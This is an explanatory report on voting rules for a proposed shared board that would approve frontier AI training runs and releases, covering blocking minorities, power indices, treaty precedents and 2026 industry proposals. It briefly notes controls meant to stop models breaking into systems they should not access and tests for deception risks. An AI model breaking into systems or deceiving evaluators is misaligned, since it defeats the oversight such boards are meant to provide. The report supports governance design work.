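# Decision rules for a shared board that approves frontier AI training runs and releases

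## What is a shared approval board, and does one exist for frontier AI?

A shared approval board is a committee that votes on whether any one of several companies may go ahead with a particular piece of work. The companies set it up together, or a public authority sets it up for them. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, that work is either a training run or a release. A training run is the computation that produces a model, or a large further stage of that computation. A release makes the model available outside the company, through a service or by publishing its weights (the numbers set during training, which anyone with the hardware can use to run the model). The applicant is the developer whose run or release the board is considering. An approval point is a stage at which the applicant's work may not continue without the board's decision.

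As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a shared approval board for the frontier AI industry. Microsoft and OpenAI have had a joint Deployment Safety Board, but it involves only those two companies. The heads of the leading laboratories have called for a common body to vet models, three companies reportedly plan a standards authority, and six have signed a White House accord on safety controls. Judging by published accounts, none of these lets a company's rivals or a panel of outsiders vote down its next model.

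### How it differs from its neighbours

An approval board decides whether a developer may train or release a particular model. A standards body writes general rules, such as a requirement that before release, developers test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and leaves decisions about individual models to others. An auditor checks whether a company follows such rules and reports the result, but someone else decides how to respond to a bad report.

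A regulator can also refuse permission, and it can usually impose fines. But its power comes from a statute, and the companies it regulates hold no seats on it, so they don't vote on each other's models. Australia is planning a regulator of this kind. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the government's 10 November announcement of a new targeted regulator that would enforce security controls, independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting, backed by "significant penalties". The government has published no draft legislation or thresholds.

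A company's own safety committee also resembles a shared approval board. It may have the power to stop work, but only at the company that appointed it, and that company can usually change the committee's membership or mandate.

One kind of body can turn into another. Several of the 2026 proposals are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that is funded by the US securities industry and polices brokers under government oversight. A similar body for AI might start by publishing tests, then gain the power to approve models if a law later made passing those tests a condition of sale. Who makes the final decision on an individual model therefore matters more than what a proposal calls the body.

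The board can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval allows a run or release that is too dangerous, and a false refusal blocks one that is acceptably safe. When members disagree, the voting rule determines which mistake the board makes more easily, but it cannot make members better at distinguishing dangerous runs and releases from acceptably safe ones.

### The parts of a decision rule

A decision rule turns members' votes, absences and abstentions into an outcome. People tend to quote it as a single number, such as "two thirds", which leaves out most of the rule, including how absences and abstentions count.

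A decision rule must first set who holds the board's seats. A board might mix developers' representatives with independent members, who have no employment or financial tie to a developer. The rule must also set a quorum, which is the number or mix of members who must be present for a decision to be valid, and the share of votes needed to pass a proposal. A simple majority is anything over half, and a supermajority is a higher share, such as two thirds or three quarters. A double majority requires a majority in each of two groups, such as independent members and developers' representatives, or under each of two ways of counting votes.

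Some boards give one named member a veto, the power to stop a proposal alone. Others work by consensus instead of voting, which means that a proposal passes if nobody present objects. A proposal can therefore pass without every member's agreement, since some may have missed the meeting or kept quiet about their doubts.

People drafting a charter most easily overlook the default outcome, which is what happens if the board reaches no decision. Suppose a developer asks to release a model, and the board splits and adjourns. With the same split vote, the developer must wait if the charter requires positive approval, but can release the model after thirty days if the charter treats that much silence as permission.

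### Who can block, and what the votes are a share of

Suppose a board has n seats and approval requires k votes in favour. If b members withhold approval, at most n − b votes remain, so the proposal fails when n − b is less than k. The smallest b that meets this condition is n − k + 1, which is called the blocking minority.

If a hypothetical board of nine requires five approvals, it takes five members to block a proposal. With six approvals required, four members can block, and with seven, three can. If all nine must approve, every member has a veto. The number of approvals required and the number of members needed to block always add up to one more than the number of seats, so each approval added to the requirement reduces the number needed to block by one. This also settles ties on boards with an even number of seats. With ten seats and six approvals required, five members can block, so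 a five–five split is a refusal.

In the formula, k is a fixed number out of all the seats. Most rules instead state a fraction, so the result depends on which total the fraction applies to. For example, seven members of the same nine-seat board might attend a meeting where four vote to approve a release, two vote against and one abstains.

| Four approvals as a share of | Result | Rule: more than half | Rule: at least two thirds |
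|---|---|---|---|
| votes cast (6) | 67% | passes | passes, exactly |
| members present (7) | 57% | passes | fails |
| all seats (9) | 44% | fails | fails |

The same votes can therefore produce an approval or a refusal, depending on a phrase in the charter. The wording around the fraction also matters. Four out of six is exactly two thirds, so under a rule of "more than two thirds" the vote would have ended in refusal on every base.

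The rows differ in how they treat members who don't vote. If the base is votes cast, abstentions aren't counted and the other members decide. If the base is members present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the base is all seats, an absence has that effect too. A representative who doesn't want to be seen opposing a competitor's model can therefore oppose it by not attending, provided the charter counts all seats.

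Counting only votes cast has the opposite weakness. Suppose the nine-seat board has a quorum of five, and five members attend. If four abstain and one votes yes, the release has 100% of the votes cast, but only one of the nine members has approved it. A charter can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of approvals as well as the fraction.

The applicant's own seat raises a similar problem. Suppose approval takes six votes out of nine and the applicant's representative has to abstain. Unless the charter also lowers the threshold, six of the remaining eight members must approve, so three refusals are enough to block the application instead of four. The conflict-of-interest clause has then changed the voting rule, perhaps without anybody intending it.

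### Plans for a common body

The current proposals followed a dispute in June 2026 over two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to TechCentral, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick put both under export controls days after their launch because Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed the severity of the flaw but had to disable both models worldwide. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules, protocol or playbook. On paper, the government already had a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release, created by an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

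In July Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a US-backed standards body modelled on FINRA and funded by the AI laboratories. It would test frontier models for cyber, biological and "deception" or agentic risks. Independent technical experts would hold a majority of the board's seats, and industry, government and the open-source community would also be represented. At first, laboratories would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a legal condition for offering a frontier model in the United States. That requirement would cover foreign and open-weight models but exempt start-ups and academic systems. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

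This plan comes closer to an approval board than the other plans for a common body, but it still differs considerably from one. It covers only releases, so a company could complete a training run and use the model internally for months before the body saw anything. "Up to 30 days" also seems to set a maximum for the reviewers' time, so a laboratory that handed over its model a week before release would presumably comply. It is also unclear what counts as passing. If the protocol yields a score with a published cut-off, the board votes once, on the protocol, and staff apply it to each model. If someone has to judge the results, the board votes on each model, and the arithmetic above applies to every vote.

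Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the voluntary stage would achieve much. He argued in TechCentral that comparable bodies in banking and finance worked because non-compliance carried real penalties, and that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". That seems right for the first stage of the Hassabis plan. It applies less to the second stage, where the penalty would be losing access to the US market, but that penalty depends on Congress or an agency making compliance a legal requirement.

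By then the other two laboratory heads had published their own plans. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted outsiders to test models before release, and a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They differed over how much of this power the government should hold. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow but still wants a public agency with the power to block a release. It would resemble the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. In this report's terms, such an agency is a regulator, and developers would have no vote.

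The three companies appear to be building something more modest than any of these plans. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body derived from Hassabis's proposal, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people familiar with the plan, who said the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

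Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal involvement. According to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, that version of the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. A fuller account in Chinese, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

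李 lists four planned functions:

- support for third-party testing of models before deployment
- rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- guidance on how laboratories should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accreditation of auditors and audit firms

All four belong to a standards body, and none is a decision on a particular model. The working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself, and how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department office that already does some of this testing. Membership was also undecided. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to fall under the first round of evaluations, though they might later if their models reached a threshold that the Authority would set. Stan notes that nobody has set out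 the Authority's enforcement powers.

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. Krishnan had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that licenses medicines. The choice of candidate may suggest that the founders want the body to have little blocking power, though this is weak evidence.

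Companies outside the three have objected to the arrangement itself. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and believes each company should be responsible for its own products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, a charge that bears on competition law.

As of early December, the Authority's launch is unconfirmed. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders were still complaining in writing that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. This is indirect evidence against a launch, because the complaint would be odd if a joint standards authority were already at work.

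### Controls that each company runs for itself

The commitments that companies have signed rely on separate bodies for each company. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary document. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, and guard against models breaking into systems they should not access. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found.

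This chain of supervision is sensible, but everyone in it is either part of the company or paid by it. If the auditor finds that the controls on a training run have failed, the company's own managers and directors decide whether the run continues. The only element companies share is a promise to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices.

Officials and companies met on 3 December to set deadlines for these commitments. According to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for implementing their internal controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to have" the independent board committee meet and review compliance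 by that date, which is the softest of the deadlines even though the committee has the best claim to be a check on management.

Individual companies have stopped or delayed their own work, which shows that approval points can exist inside a firm. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Amodei announced in a 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic was delaying pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of a training run) for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he attributed the delay to a higher safety requirement rather than to any incident, and that he would extend it if Anthropic judged its own progress on security by January to be unsatisfactory.

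Amodei's essay sets out five principles for federal legislation that, unlike the Hassabis plan, also cover training. Developers would have to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and a regulator could ban a release. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee. The law would restrict AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement. For the overall pace of development, he prefers a rule that forbids companies from training or deploying models above a given capability without matching safeguards, with an agency setting the levels. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones, and that the agency could extend this wait considerably. Deciding whether to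 extend it would give the agency real approval power over individual models at that stage.

The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audited risk reports but asks who would audit them and who would decide whether they are good enough. He thinks a developer who wanted to game such a report could do so under almost any specification. His complaint about enforcement applies equally to a board, whose members would have to vote on ambiguous reports.

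Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman published their own essay, "People must remain in control of the future", on the same day. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises its two principles: there should be limits, which can rise over time, on how far AI systems exceed human intelligence, and developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would centre on monitorability, roughly whether people can follow what the model is doing. OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other evaluations. According to UA.News, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, so their figures are hard to compare.

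A series of thresholds that each require proof is a series of approval points, but it has no one to give the approval. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), Altman and Brockman accept that interpreting the criteria will take some judgement and that the laboratories alone should not decide how far AI may surpass people. Yet UA.News says their essay does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

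### The missing numbers

None of the accounts cited above of the Hassabis plan, the Standards Authority, the Accord or the two November essays gives a quorum, an approval threshold or a veto. The closest provision is Hassabis's proposed majority of independent experts, which concerns the board's membership and doesn't set how many members must agree.

The omission matters because the number of votes required determines who can approve or block a model. Suppose, for illustration, that his board has nine members, with five independent experts and four people from industry, government and the open-source community. If approval takes five votes, the experts can approve a model even if the other four object. If it takes six, which sounds more cautious, the experts need at least one vote from outside their group, so the other four can together block a model that every expert considers safe.

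## Who should have votes, and how should they be weighted?

In the nine-seat example, the five experts vote one way and the other four members vote the other way. Real boards split less neatly, and a threshold means little until the drafters have settled who may vote on a given application and how much each vote counts.

### Developers, outsiders or both

A board of only developers would have the most technical knowledge. Few people outside the leading laboratories have managed a frontier training run or seen one go wrong. ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders doubt whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the expertise or the money to examine the newest models properly. The companies could also start such a board without waiting for Congress.

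But developers can share what they know without having a vote, by providing test results, explaining them and answering questions. On a developers' board, every member competes with the applicant and will soon be an applicant itself, so no member is disinterested. The board would also cover only the companies that join. Meta's chief executive rejects common standards altogether, and 李 reports a worry within the industry that makers of open-source models could be excluded from writing standards they later have to meet.

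Such a board would also have little claim to decide on the public's behalf. Wheeler complains in TechCentral that a process confined to the companies solves their problems while letting governments look busy. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, says that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, and that the planned Standards Authority has no such overseer. Austin also cites a poll in which 86% of Americans backed independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The poll is decent evidence against a board made up only of developers, but a much weaker guide to what should replace it, since "independent" could describe anything from a panel of professors to a federal agency.

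A mixed board can include developers but leave them in the minority, as Hassabis proposes. A loose precedent is COMSAT, the company that the US government set up under a 1962 law to build a satellite network with other countries. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research group Forethought, reports that six of COMSAT's 15 directors represented telecommunications carriers, six represented the general public, and the President appointed three. No group had the eight votes needed for a majority. If each group had voted together, any two could have formed a majority, so the President's three directors would have counted for as much as the carriers' six.

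Mixing developers and independent members on one board allows a developer's engineer to tell the others, before they vote, that they have misread a test. But it also gives a minority that votes together more influence than its share of the seats. If approval takes five votes out of nine, four developers who agree need to persuade only one of the five independents, who must be unanimous to win without them.

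The third option gives votes only to independent members and has developers advise them, so no voter gains or loses money when a model is delayed. The usual objection is that such a board knows only what the applicant chooses to tell it. That is a serious problem, but giving the applicant's rivals a vote doesn't solve it, because they don't know what happened inside the applicant's laboratory either. The board would learn more from a right to inspect, such as the employee-level access for outside evaluators that Amodei proposes.

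Finding knowledgeable members without conflicts of interest is harder. According to 李, the possible science advisers to the Standards Authority include Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano has the knowledge but would be an awkward choice to vote on an OpenAI model, and many other people with comparable experience have worked for a developer or own shares in one.

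Independent members may also lean towards refusal, because they will be blamed for a false approval that ends in disaster, while a false refusal mostly harms the applicant and its customers. Independence from companies also doesn't make a board representative. TechCentral observes that the Hassabis plan gives no African government a voice in a body that would decide which models reach African markets. Those governments would still have no voice if the independent members were American professors.

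For decisions on individual models, the third option still looks best. Developers mainly contribute information, which they can provide without voting, and a vote would let their conflict of interest affect the decision. The argument is weaker for general rules, such as how to test models for biological-weapons capabilities, because developers have to carry out these rules and may know that a proposed one is unworkable.

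### Recusal leaves the rivals voting

Recusal means that a member with a personal stake in a decision stands aside from it. Almost any charter would require this of the applicant. It prevents the most obvious conflict of interest, a company approving its own model, but on a board of developers it leaves the decision to the applicant's competitors.

Those competitors could be biased for or against the applicant. A company that is three months behind the applicant gains from a three-month delay, which gives it a reason to refuse. It also expects to bring its own model to the board soon and may not want to set a strict precedent, which gives it a reason to approve. The two motives don't reliably cancel out, and outsiders would struggle to tell either of them from an honest judgement about safety.

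Investments between developers also make it harder to decide who may vote. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had one seat on a board and Anthropic applied to release a model. Anthropic would not vote. Google has invested in Anthropic, so a strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude Google too and leave OpenAI to decide alone. A looser rule would let Google vote on the release despite its stake in Anthropic.

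Independent members make it harder for rival developers to block an applicant's model, but how much harder depends on the approval threshold. Suppose a nine-seat board has five independent members and four developers, one of which is the applicant and does not vote. If approval takes five votes, the three rivals need at least one independent member to join them to block the model, but if it takes six, they can block it even when all five independent members approve.

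A stricter rule would let developers vote only on general standards, never on individual applications. A company could still push for a test that it expects a competitor to fail, but the same test would apply to the company itself, which would restrain it somewhat.

### Voting weight is not voting power

So far each member has had one vote. Some international organisations, including the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, give larger members more votes, and developers might ask for votes in proportion to their computing power or revenue. They could argue that a company with a tenth of the industry's computers shouldn't have as many votes as one with half of them.

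A member with 10% of the votes doesn't necessarily have 10% of the influence. A member's votes matter only when they change the result, and how often that can happen depends on the threshold and on everyone else's weights.

In 1954, the economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power. They considered every order in which members could join a coalition in favour of a proposal, one at a time. In each order, the member whose votes bring the total up to the threshold is pivotal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal. On a board of n members, each losing coalition of s others that a member can turn into a winning one adds s!(n − s − 1)!/n! to that member's index. The first factorial counts the orders in which the s others can join before the member, and the second counts the orders in which the rest can join after it.

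The Banzhaf index counts the cases in which a winning coalition would lose if a particular member left, regardless of the order in which members joined. Each case is a swing for that member, and a member's index is its share of all the swings.

The Council of the European Economic Community, where ministers from the six founding states voted, shows how much a member's voting weight can differ from its power to affect decisions. From 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass.

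| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, West Germany, Italy (each) | 4 | 23.5% | 23.3% | 23.8% |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 2 | 11.8% | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

Luxembourg scored zero because it could be pivotal only by joining a coalition with exactly 11 votes. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so no combination of them came to 11. Any coalition of them had either 12 or more votes and didn't need Luxembourg, or 10 or fewer and would still fall short with it. Belgium's score was higher than its share of the votes. It was pivotal when two large countries and the Netherlands had joined before it, with or without Luxembourg, which happens in 108 of the 720 possible orderings.

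Luxembourg did have some power when the Council acted without a Commission proposal. The 12 votes then had to come from at least four countries, so the three large countries needed a fourth, which could be Luxembourg.

The same thing can happen on a board that weights votes by computing power. For example, three large developers might have five votes each and a small developer one, with eight votes needed to approve a model. Any two large developers have ten votes and can approve a model, while one large developer and the small one have six and can't. The small developer has one sixteenth of the votes but is never pivotal. Its vote would change the result only if the others cast exactly 7 votes for approval, and they can only cast 0, 5, 10 or 15.

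If the threshold rises to 11, about two thirds of the 16 votes, two large developers no longer have enough votes unless the small one joins them. Approval now takes any three of the four members, so all four have equal power. The small developer's share of power rises from zero to a quarter, although it has the same number of votes as before.

Recusal further distorts the weights. With the threshold at eight, a small applicant needs the votes of two of the three large developers. A large applicant needs both of its large rivals, because one of them and the small developer together have only six votes, so either rival can block the release alone. Computing power also changes whenever a developer opens a data centre. If one large developer doubled its capacity and its votes rose to ten, it could approve any rival's model alone.

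Both indices are calculated as if every ordering or coalition were equally likely, but real members' loyalties make some more likely than others. On the nine-seat board with five independents, four developers and a threshold of five, each member has a ninth of the power if all nine decide separately. If the developers always vote together while the independents don't, the developers' bloc is pivotal in two thirds of the orderings with only 44% of the seats. If the independents also vote as a bloc, they have all the power. A power index can't predict how a board will vote, but it is a good way to check a charter for seats like Luxembourg's.

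### Requiring two majorities

A double majority respects both size and equality without combining them into a single number. Under Article 16 of the Treaty on European Union, the EU Council normally adopts a Commission proposal if 55% of the member states vote for it (15 of the 27) and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. The first requirement protects small countries, and the second protects large ones. Any 13 states can block a proposal, even the 13 smallest, which together have only about a tenth of the population.

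The population requirement alone would give the largest states considerable power to block decisions. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half the EU's people, so together they could keep support below the required 65%. The treaty therefore requires a blocking minority on population to include at least four states. An AI board that weighted votes by size might want a similar clause so that two or three companies couldn't veto any decision they opposed.

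The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, is a closer parallel because it restricts what an industry may produce. Under Article 2(9), its parties can adopt an "adjustment" that tightens the limits on chemicals already covered. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, if they include a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special treatment and a majority of all the other countries. The adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

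Under the Montreal Protocol's original 1987 voting rule, a two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which favoured the countries that used most of them. A 1990 amendment replaced this requirement with separate majorities among developing and developed countries. Weighting votes on an AI board by computing power would repeat the original design, since the companies with the most activity to restrict would have the most votes. In practice, the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, so any effect of the voting rule comes through the bargaining beforehand.

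Decisions on individual models should not require separate majorities of independents and developers. Suppose a nine-seat board needed a majority of its five independents and a majority of the developers still voting. With the applicant recused, three developers remain, and two of them could block a model that all five independents had approved. The same rule is easier to defend for a general safety standard, because the standard affects both groups. A board that wants a second check on individual models could split its independent members, for instance into security specialists and people chosen to represent the public, and require a majority of each.

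### How Intelsat limited its largest member

Any international AI body would have to deal with one country being far ahead of the rest, as did Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. According to Forethought, Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964 set each member's votes by its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Some long-distance domestic calls also counted, which raised the American share further because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes.

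Later members could never hold more than 17% of the votes between them, and their votes came proportionally out of the founders' shares. Forethought puts the resulting American minimum at 50.5%, but 83% of the initial American share of 60.1% is 49.9%, so one of these figures is probably slightly off. Even so, the arrangement was fairly clearly intended to ensure that no decision could pass without the United States, however many countries joined.

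With a simple majority, the United States could also have passed anything alone, and its power index would have been 100%. The agreements prevented this on 14 kinds of important decision, which needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. The United States therefore needed the support of at least one European country. For some of the 14, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

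The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40% regardless of its share of use and added an assembly in which each country had one vote. Forethought also notes that members took most decisions under the interim agreements unanimously. This is some evidence that the weights didn't damage cooperation, but it comes from one organisation, whose satellites posed far smaller dangers than people fear from frontier AI.

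### Votes in proposals for international AI bodies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI able to do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. The note describes itself as work in progress and its details as probably wrong, but it contains the most exact voting rule of the AI proposals discussed here. Member countries would jointly own a project to build AGI and vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would have 52%, and eight other founders, including the United Kingdom, Japan and the Netherlands, would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also buy equity, but without votes.

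Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought defends this as necessary to secure American participation and avoid bureaucracy. Other countries would have real influence over a small number of major decisions, including when to deploy a model and when to release its weights.

In the summary, major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, six must agree, so any four can block. The draft treaty requires only two thirds of the vote share. If all the equity carried votes, the United States, with 52 points, would need another 14.7, which is almost everything the other founders have, unless later members helped. But companies' equity carries no votes. If it is also excluded from the total and companies buy 22 of the 23 points on sale, the United States has 52 of the remaining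 78 points, exactly two thirds, and can take every major decision alone. The treaty's omission of the founder requirement matters because that requirement would prevent this.

The plan also leaves a gap in how training runs are approved. Members would need the project's permission to train their own models with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps in a training run. That permission isn't on the list of major decisions, so it would apparently take only a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. The plan would give all the other founders access to kill switches in the project's data centres, in addition to their votes. It would also keep model weights encrypted, if that proves technically feasible, unless two thirds of the founders agreed to unlock them.

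*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that initially gives the United States and China equal power. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The two countries would form an Executive Council. Both must agree to any new measure, and either can veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. Other countries may join the Council later or attend some of its discussions. In urgent cases, the head of the technical body can change the limits on training without the Council's prior approval, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

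The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit that between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, either of whom can refuse or demand changes. This amounts to an approval vote on training, but it covers only models well short of the frontier. The technical body can also order a pause if a run shows worrying capabilities. Each Council member can veto that body's decisions, and the articles on the Council and on training don't require a country to recuse itself when its own developer is involved, so the United States could apparently cancel a pause on an American run.

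Other proposals leave the voting rules undecided. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, provides for yearly conferences to review the limits on training and a future agency to adjust those limits, but the articles creating the conferences and agency contain no voting rule. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would put all advanced AI development in one international institution. Many countries would observe the ban on such work elsewhere, but few would take part in the most sensitive research. The paper cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for cooperation but doesn't discuss its double majority or specify any seats or votes. A later policy paper, *Taking control* (2023), says the consortium would bring "democratic oversight". The consortium would build more capable models only after its existing ones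 had proved safe, but neither paper specifies which countries would vote on whether they had.

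## How large a majority should approval need?

The board's charter has to say how many yes votes approve a model. One way to choose the number is to treat the vote like a medical test, where a lower cut-off for a positive result catches more disease but also alarms more healthy patients. Requiring more yes votes will likewise lead to fewer false approvals but more false refusals.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied a two-reviewer version of this problem in *Human fallibility and economic organization* (1985). What they call a polyarchy accepts a project if either reviewer approves it, while a hierarchy requires both to approve. If each reviewer independently approves with probability p, the polyarchy accepts the project with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p². Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. The polyarchy then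 accepts 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 64% and 9%. Which rule is better depends on how common bad projects are and how much damage they do.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, extended the analysis to larger committees, where the designer chooses both the number of members and how many must agree. A bigger board isn't always better, because extra members make evaluation more thorough but also more expensive.

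### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for letting a group decide goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published it in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. It assumes that a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and that every member has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly. It also assumes that the members' judgements are independent, so one member being right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that a majority is right rises as an odd-sized group grows, and it approaches certainty.

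If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 65% of the time on a board of three, 73% on a board of nine, and 98% on a board of 101. Each judgement is like a toss of a coin biased towards the truth, and the bias shows more reliably over many tosses.

The theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer. "Is this model safe enough?" has one only if somebody has defined "safe enough", which is a good reason to define it in the charter or a published standard before anyone votes. Members may also be better at recognising safe models than unsafe ones, so a later version of the theorem requires each member to be right more than half the time about each kind.

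Both versions show that majorities become more accurate as groups grow, but this doesn't make a simple majority the best rule for an approval board, because one kind of error may be much worse than the other and neither version accounts for that.

### What each extra vote buys

On a hypothetical board of nine members who judge independently, each member votes yes with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.3 if it is unsafe. The probability of at least k yes votes is the sum of 9!/(j!(9 − j)!) × pʲ(1 − p)⁹⁻ʲ for j from k to 9, where p is 0.8 for a safe model and 0.3 for an unsafe one.

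| Yes votes needed | Safe models approved | Unsafe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.0% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 91.4% | 2.5% |
| 7 | 73.8% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 43.6% | 0.04% |
| 9 | 13.4% | 0.002% |

A simple majority does far better than a single member, who would approve 30% of unsafe models. Requiring six votes instead of five removes about three quarters of the remaining false approvals and lowers the share of safe models approved by less than 7 percentage points. Later increases block many more safe models. Going from eight votes to nine prevents about four false approvals in every 10,000 unsafe models, but reduces the share of safe models approved from 43.6% to 13.4%.

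These results depend heavily on how well the members judge. If weaker evidence changed each member's probability of voting yes to 0.7 for a safe model and 0.4 for an unsafe one, a seven-vote rule would approve only 46% of safe models and let through 2.5% of unsafe ones. Both error rates would be higher than before, and changing the threshold would not fix both.

### Working out the best threshold

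Choosing a row from the table requires two more numbers: the odds, before the board votes, that a model is safe, and the number of false refusals that would do as much harm as one false approval.

Suppose nine in ten applications are safe, which makes the prior odds 9 to 1. Of 1,000 applications, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. With a threshold of seven, the board refuses about 236 of the safe models and approves 0.43 of the unsafe ones on average. If a false approval is 100 times as costly as a false refusal, the total cost is 236 plus 43, or 279 in units of one false refusal. The same calculation for the other thresholds gives these totals:

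| Yes votes needed | False approval 10 times as costly | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 116 | 1,006 | 9,898 |
| 6 | **102** | 330 | 2,607 |
| 7 | 240 | **279** | 665 |
| 8 | 508 | 512 | **551** |
| 9 | 779 | 779 | 781 |

The best threshold is six votes at a ratio of 10, seven at 100 and eight at 1,000.

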